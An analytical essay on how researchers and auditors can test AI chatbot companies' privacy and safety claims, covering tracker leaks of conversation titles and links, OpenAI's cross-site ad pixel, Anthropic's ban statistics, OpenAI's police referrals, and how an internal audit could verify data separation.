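### Promises, plans and test accounts

Anyone can read a privacy policy, and researchers can compare many at once. IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* describes an analysis of five chatbots' policies and interfaces, including how providers may reuse conversations for training. *Only 14 of 29 AI products let users stop ad data sharing* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a broader audit. Such work can show what choices a company offers, but not whether its servers apply them.

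Outsiders can compare past versions of a policy to find out when its wording changed. Cornelißen (2026), in *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter*, notes that OpenAI added a passage about third-party trackers to its privacy policy on 15 August 2026, about three months after researchers had published findings on trackers in ChatGPT. The new passage shows that OpenAI changed its description, but the trackers may have been there all along.

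Job adverts can reveal a plan before a product exists. *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (Zoltan, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini app has no ads yet, but that Google is hiring someone to work on them. This makes it more likely that Google will use Gemini's data commercially, but doesn't show which data it would use. Statements to investors are most useful when they include a figure, such as Meta's estimate that Apple's tracking prompt would cost it about $10 billion.

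Test accounts can reveal what a service does in a particular case. Venkatadri and colleagues used them to show that Facebook let advertisers match phone numbers that users had provided for security, and 404 Media bought ads to see which targeting options ChatGPT offers. But a handful of accounts can't show how many users a practice affects.

Leaked or published code can show what a company is building. Digiday's *OpenAI builds tool to track whether ChatGPT ads convert* used code from someone with access to it to show that OpenAI was working on a tracking pixel, code that reports what visitors do on a website. Code can also suggest activity that isn't happening. LeakyLM, a May 2026 report by the Spanish research institute IMDEA Networks, found that ChatGPT's settings allowed its web page to contact advertising services including Facebook and TikTok, but the researchers never saw it contact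 them.

### The IMDEA study of nine chatbots

The same institute followed its May report with a larger study of network traffic. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Le Chat and Meta AI. The researchers tested all nine in a web browser and the eight available Android apps on a phone.

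*6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) describes tests that researchers ran in Spain in May 2026, using prompts in which a user asked about a medical condition. The researchers compared guest, free and paid accounts, and shared and unshared conversations. They also compared ignoring the cookie banner, rejecting non-essential cookies and accepting everything. They used browser tools and a specially prepared phone to record where each service sent data.

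Every service contacted at least one advertising or tracking company. The researchers found 124 outside domains belonging to 44 organisations, 34 of which they classed as advertising and tracking services. Google's advertising and tag-management products appeared in seven of the web versions, and its Firebase tools appeared in all eight apps.

Contacting a tracker does not necessarily mean sending it part of a conversation. Oliveira and colleagues found that six of the nine web versions and three of the eight apps did so. The table combines details from Cornelißen and Zahn's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok*.

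| What the service sent | Examples |
|---|---|
| Link to the conversation | Five web versions, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok |
| Title of the conversation | Grok, Gemini and Le Chat |
| Screenshot and the latest prompt | Grok, when someone had shared the conversation |
| Text the user typed | Perplexity's Android app, to a testing service called Wingify |

A chat's title can reveal a lot. MacSouverain's *Ton IA parle aux régies pub, coupe son micro* (2026) gives the example of a chat that Grok titled "Early Parkinson's Disease Symptoms". The services often sent such details with an identifier, such as a hashed email address, that could link them to a known person.

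Rejecting cookies reduced the tracking but did not end it. Trackers kept collecting data at four of the nine services, according to Cornelißen, and paying for a subscription made no clear difference. Rijo reports that 80.8% of third-party services stayed active after a rejection. That figure does not measure how much data the services received, and the outside companies in the study included error-reporting and customer-support providers as well as advertisers.

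On Claude, rejecting cookies stopped Meta's tracking pixel and the forwarding of data to advertising platforms, but Intercom, which runs the customer support window, still received the user's email address and the link to the conversation. Anthropic classes Intercom as "necessary", so users cannot refuse it. LeakyLM found that Intercom received the current page's URL about every two minutes, even if the user never opened the support window.

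A support tool needs to identify who is asking for help, but it hardly needs a record of conversations from someone who hasn't asked. The tool may work this way by default. Still, the example shows how outsiders can use network traffic to test a company's claim that a data flow is necessary.

Claude's Android app sent location coordinates and a device identifier to Sift Science, a fraud-detection service. DeepSeek contacted two services that public reports link to device fingerprinting and risk scoring. Sending data to these services fits a safety purpose, because an unexpected location or device can reveal a stolen account. But location and device data are also useful for advertising, and outsiders can't tell from the traffic whether anyone later used the data that way.

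#### What the leaks say about motive

Leaks to trackers are common beyond these nine services. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan and Vekaria, 2026) found that 17 of 20 chatbots shared information with third parties. Three of them sent readable conversation text to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that lets website owners replay what a visitor saw and did.

*Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) examined 42 AI platforms, including specialised ones for health, law and education. It found that 21 sent conversation titles to trackers and nine sent users' exact prompts. The trackers' code was built to collect descriptions of ordinary web pages, such as their titles. On chatbot pages, the same code inadvertently picked up parts of conversations.

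A leak is weak evidence that a company meant to sell conversations, because a developer who adds a standard tracking tool to count visitors could cause one by accident. An accident is a less plausible explanation if the company keeps the tool after researchers have explained the leak. IMDEA told xAI about the leak in Grok on 17 April, and Cornelißen reports that xAI had not replied by the time of the September manuscript.

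ndurner, in *LeakyLM*, objects that the May report was more dramatic than its evidence. A tracker that receives a link can read the conversation only if the link opens without a login. This was the case for Grok and some Perplexity chats, but not for ChatGPT or Claude unless the user had shared the conversation. The IMDEA researchers themselves say they have no evidence that trackers read any chats. The objection is right about access, though a title or an email address can be sensitive even if the link doesn't open.

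Traffic studies also go out of date quickly. In May, LeakyLM reported that Grok contacted Google Analytics no matter what the user chose in the cookie banner. MacSouverain, summarising the later study, says rejecting cookies stopped all such tracking of a user's own conversations on the web. The service may have changed between the tests, or the researchers may have classified the traffic differently.

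### Why traffic stops at the server

Researchers can record what a phone sends because they control the phone. Software on the device can read each message before the app encrypts it. This method records only what passes between the phone and the first server.

A user's phone sends the same message and receives the same reply whether or not the invented app's company later copies the user's phone number from its security database into its advertising database. The recorded traffic is therefore no evidence either way about whether the company made the copy.

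Companies can also send data to outside partners from their own servers. LeakyLM found a configuration file indicating that, if a user accepted all cookies, Anthropic's servers would forward events on Claude to eleven outside services, including Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok. The Facebook settings allowed the user's email address and country to be sent but blocked the conversation title. The researchers could read these settings because the browser downloaded them, but they could not watch Anthropic's servers send the data or check that the servers followed the settings.

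Outsiders can sometimes get around this limit by planting something unique and waiting for it to reappear. The IMDEA researchers put links that nobody else knew about into conversations with Grok. According to Cornelißen, the links were opened from 70 internet addresses in 14 countries over the following hours and days. This showed that the links had been passed on outside the conversation, but not by whom or why. If nobody had opened the links, a company could still have stored them.

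### OpenAI's pixels on other websites

OpenAI gives advertisers a tracking pixel to put on their own websites. OpenAI's guide, *JavaScript Pixel*, describes it as a way to measure what people do after clicking an ad in ChatGPT. An independent researcher who publishes as Buchodi found 936 of these pixels on 1,029 website addresses over several months (Buchodi, 2026, *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*). That is a minimum, since it counts only pixels in the traffic Buchodi collected.

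Buchodi also worked out how the pixels can recognise a ChatGPT user:

1. ChatGPT creates a random identifier for the user's browser.
2. OpenAI's server signs a short-lived token that contains both this identifier and a code for the user's account.
3. OpenAI's advertising server stores the identifier in the browser as a cookie that lasts a year.
4. When the user visits an advertiser's website, the browser loads OpenAI's pixel and sends the cookie with the request.

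OpenAI received the same identifier from Buchodi's own phone on 12 commercial websites, including the pet shop Chewy and the furniture retailer Wayfair. The pixel also sent the page's address, without any search terms. Some addresses in the wider data referred to a medical condition or help with debt.

The pixel can also collect email addresses and phone numbers from the advertiser's page and send them in hashed form. OpenAI calls this automatic matching, and advertisers had turned it on for 638 of the 881 pixels whose setting Buchodi could see. Automatic matching gives OpenAI another source of phone numbers to compare with its users' accounts, but outsiders can't tell from the traffic whether the comparison includes numbers that people gave for login security.

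Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Users Could Be Tracked Across Websites Through OpenAI's New Ad Cookie* (2026) points out that nobody had observed the final match on OpenAI's servers. The match is therefore an inference, but there is strong evidence that the system was designed to make it. The token contains everything OpenAI needs to make the connection, and a company would have little reason to build such a token if it never meant to use it.

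OpenAI's *Cookie policy* lists cookies by name, duration and purpose. Buchodi found this cookie under analytics, which covers understanding how people use OpenAI's services. Every token that Buchodi decoded recorded consent to analytics. A user who allows analytics but refuses marketing would therefore apparently still get the cookie. Buchodi asked OpenAI about this on 14 September, but OpenAI's reply did not answer the question.

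The method has limits. Buchodi observed the cookie in Chrome on Android, where only about one ChatGPT session in five produced a token. Browsers on iPhones block this kind of cookie. OpenAI presents the pixel as an advertising tool, so the findings are not evidence that any safety measure is a pretext. But they show that a company's own label for a data flow can be too narrow, and the same could happen with a cookie labelled "security".

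### Counting bans and referrals

Outsiders can also ask whether a company publishes evidence that its safety measure prevents harm. A company needs to know whether a check works if it runs the check to protect people, but not if it wants only the data the check collects.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) states that in the second half of 2025 Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. The total does not separate bans for dangerous misuse from bans for other reasons, which can include breaking the commercial terms or using Claude from an unsupported country.

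The figures do not give an error rate either. Anthropic granted about 3.3% of appeals, overturning only 0.12% of all bans. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 47,000 bans would have been mistakes. The true number could be much lower, because someone running a thousand spam accounts has little reason to appeal. It could be higher if many honest users gave up or reviewers wrongly rejected their appeals.

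Two invented apps show why a count of bans says little about protection.

| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Banned accounts that were abusive | 9,500 | 2,000 |
| All abusive accounts on the service | 12,000 | 40,000 |
| Share of bans that were correct | 95% | 20% |
| Share of abusive accounts caught | 79% | 5% |

Both companies could publish the same number. Even App A might have prevented little harm if the spammers opened new accounts the next day, which is cheap when a fake American phone verification costs about 26 cents. To measure protection, a company has to compare the harm that happened with a baseline, the harm that would have happened without the bans.

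OpenAI's figures on police referrals have the same problem. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the number on 30 October and said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. OpenAI did not say how many referrals led to charges, how many conversations it had searched, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. A rise next quarter could mean more plots, more users, a more sensitive detector or more false alarms.

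OpenAI linked to a report about a Brazilian farmer police arrested after he allegedly talked to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son. He spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. The case shows that OpenAI's monitoring can lead police to someone who may be dangerous, but not how many dangerous people the system missed or how many harmless people it reported.

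The police referrals that OpenAI discloses are still evidence that it uses its monitoring for protection, because they earn it nothing directly. But they may also reduce its legal risk, and OpenAI could also use the same monitoring data commercially.

A company can produce better figures by having reviewers check random samples of banned and unbanned accounts, to estimate how many bans were wrong and how many violators it missed. It can also introduce a measure in some randomly chosen places first and compare the results with those elsewhere. Meta's internal finding that verifying advertisers cut scam ads by as much as 29% was closer to this kind of evidence, but the public learned of it only through leaked documents.

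Companies have reasons to keep such results private. A detailed breakdown of errors could help attackers find weak spots, and an overall error rate could help people suing the company. Withholding them is therefore only weak evidence against a safety motive. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, with the first due in early 2027, that will cover how effective its safeguards are, but it has not committed to publishing error rates.

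### What an audit would have to check

An auditor with access to a company's systems could see what happens to safety data after it reaches the servers. To check that the data had been deleted, the auditor would first need a list of every place that holds it, including backups, error logs and suppliers' systems. For age checks on ChatGPT, the auditor would need access to the systems of Persona, which collects the selfies. The auditor would also need to check data from appeals, since the Discord breach exposed documents that users had sent to challenge decisions about their age.

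The auditor could then search for a random sample of records that the company should already have deleted. If 1% of all such records had survived, a sample of 300 would include at least one surviving record about 95% of the time. The test covers only the systems on the list, so the auditor also needs permission to look for copies elsewhere. Some exceptions will be legitimate, such as a conversation that a court has ordered the company to keep, but the company should be able to give a reason for each.

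A company can delete a conversation and still keep what it made from it, such as a risk score, an advertising category or a model trained on the data. The audit therefore has to cover these as well, or a company could pass by deleting every message after 30 days and keeping a profile based on the messages.

To check separation from advertising, an auditor would need to:

- see which staff and programs have permission to read the safety data, and the logs of when they did so;
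- trace each piece of data in the advertising system back to the place where the user provided it;
- create test accounts with phone numbers given only for security, and see whether those numbers match an advertiser's list;
- repeat the checks without warning, because an engineer can connect two databases in an afternoon.

Venkatadri and colleagues had to infer matches from Facebook's blurred audience estimates. An auditor inside the company could look up the exact result and see whether the match came from a deliberate design or from a database that mixed all phone numbers together.

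These checks would establish what a measure does. To learn why the company adopted it, the auditor would also need the documents in which managers proposed and approved it, including any revenue forecasts. A record showing that the safety team asked for a phone check two years before anyone mentioned ad matching would support the company's account. The Apple case shows how informative such records can be, but a judge had to order Apple to hand them over.

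Auditors need the right to publish their findings as much as they need access. They should be able to say which systems the company did not let them examine, because a clean result means little if the company chose what to show. They can publish much of the useful information without exposing secrets. For example, an auditor could report that phone numbers collected for security never reach the advertising system, and leave out how the company detects fraud.
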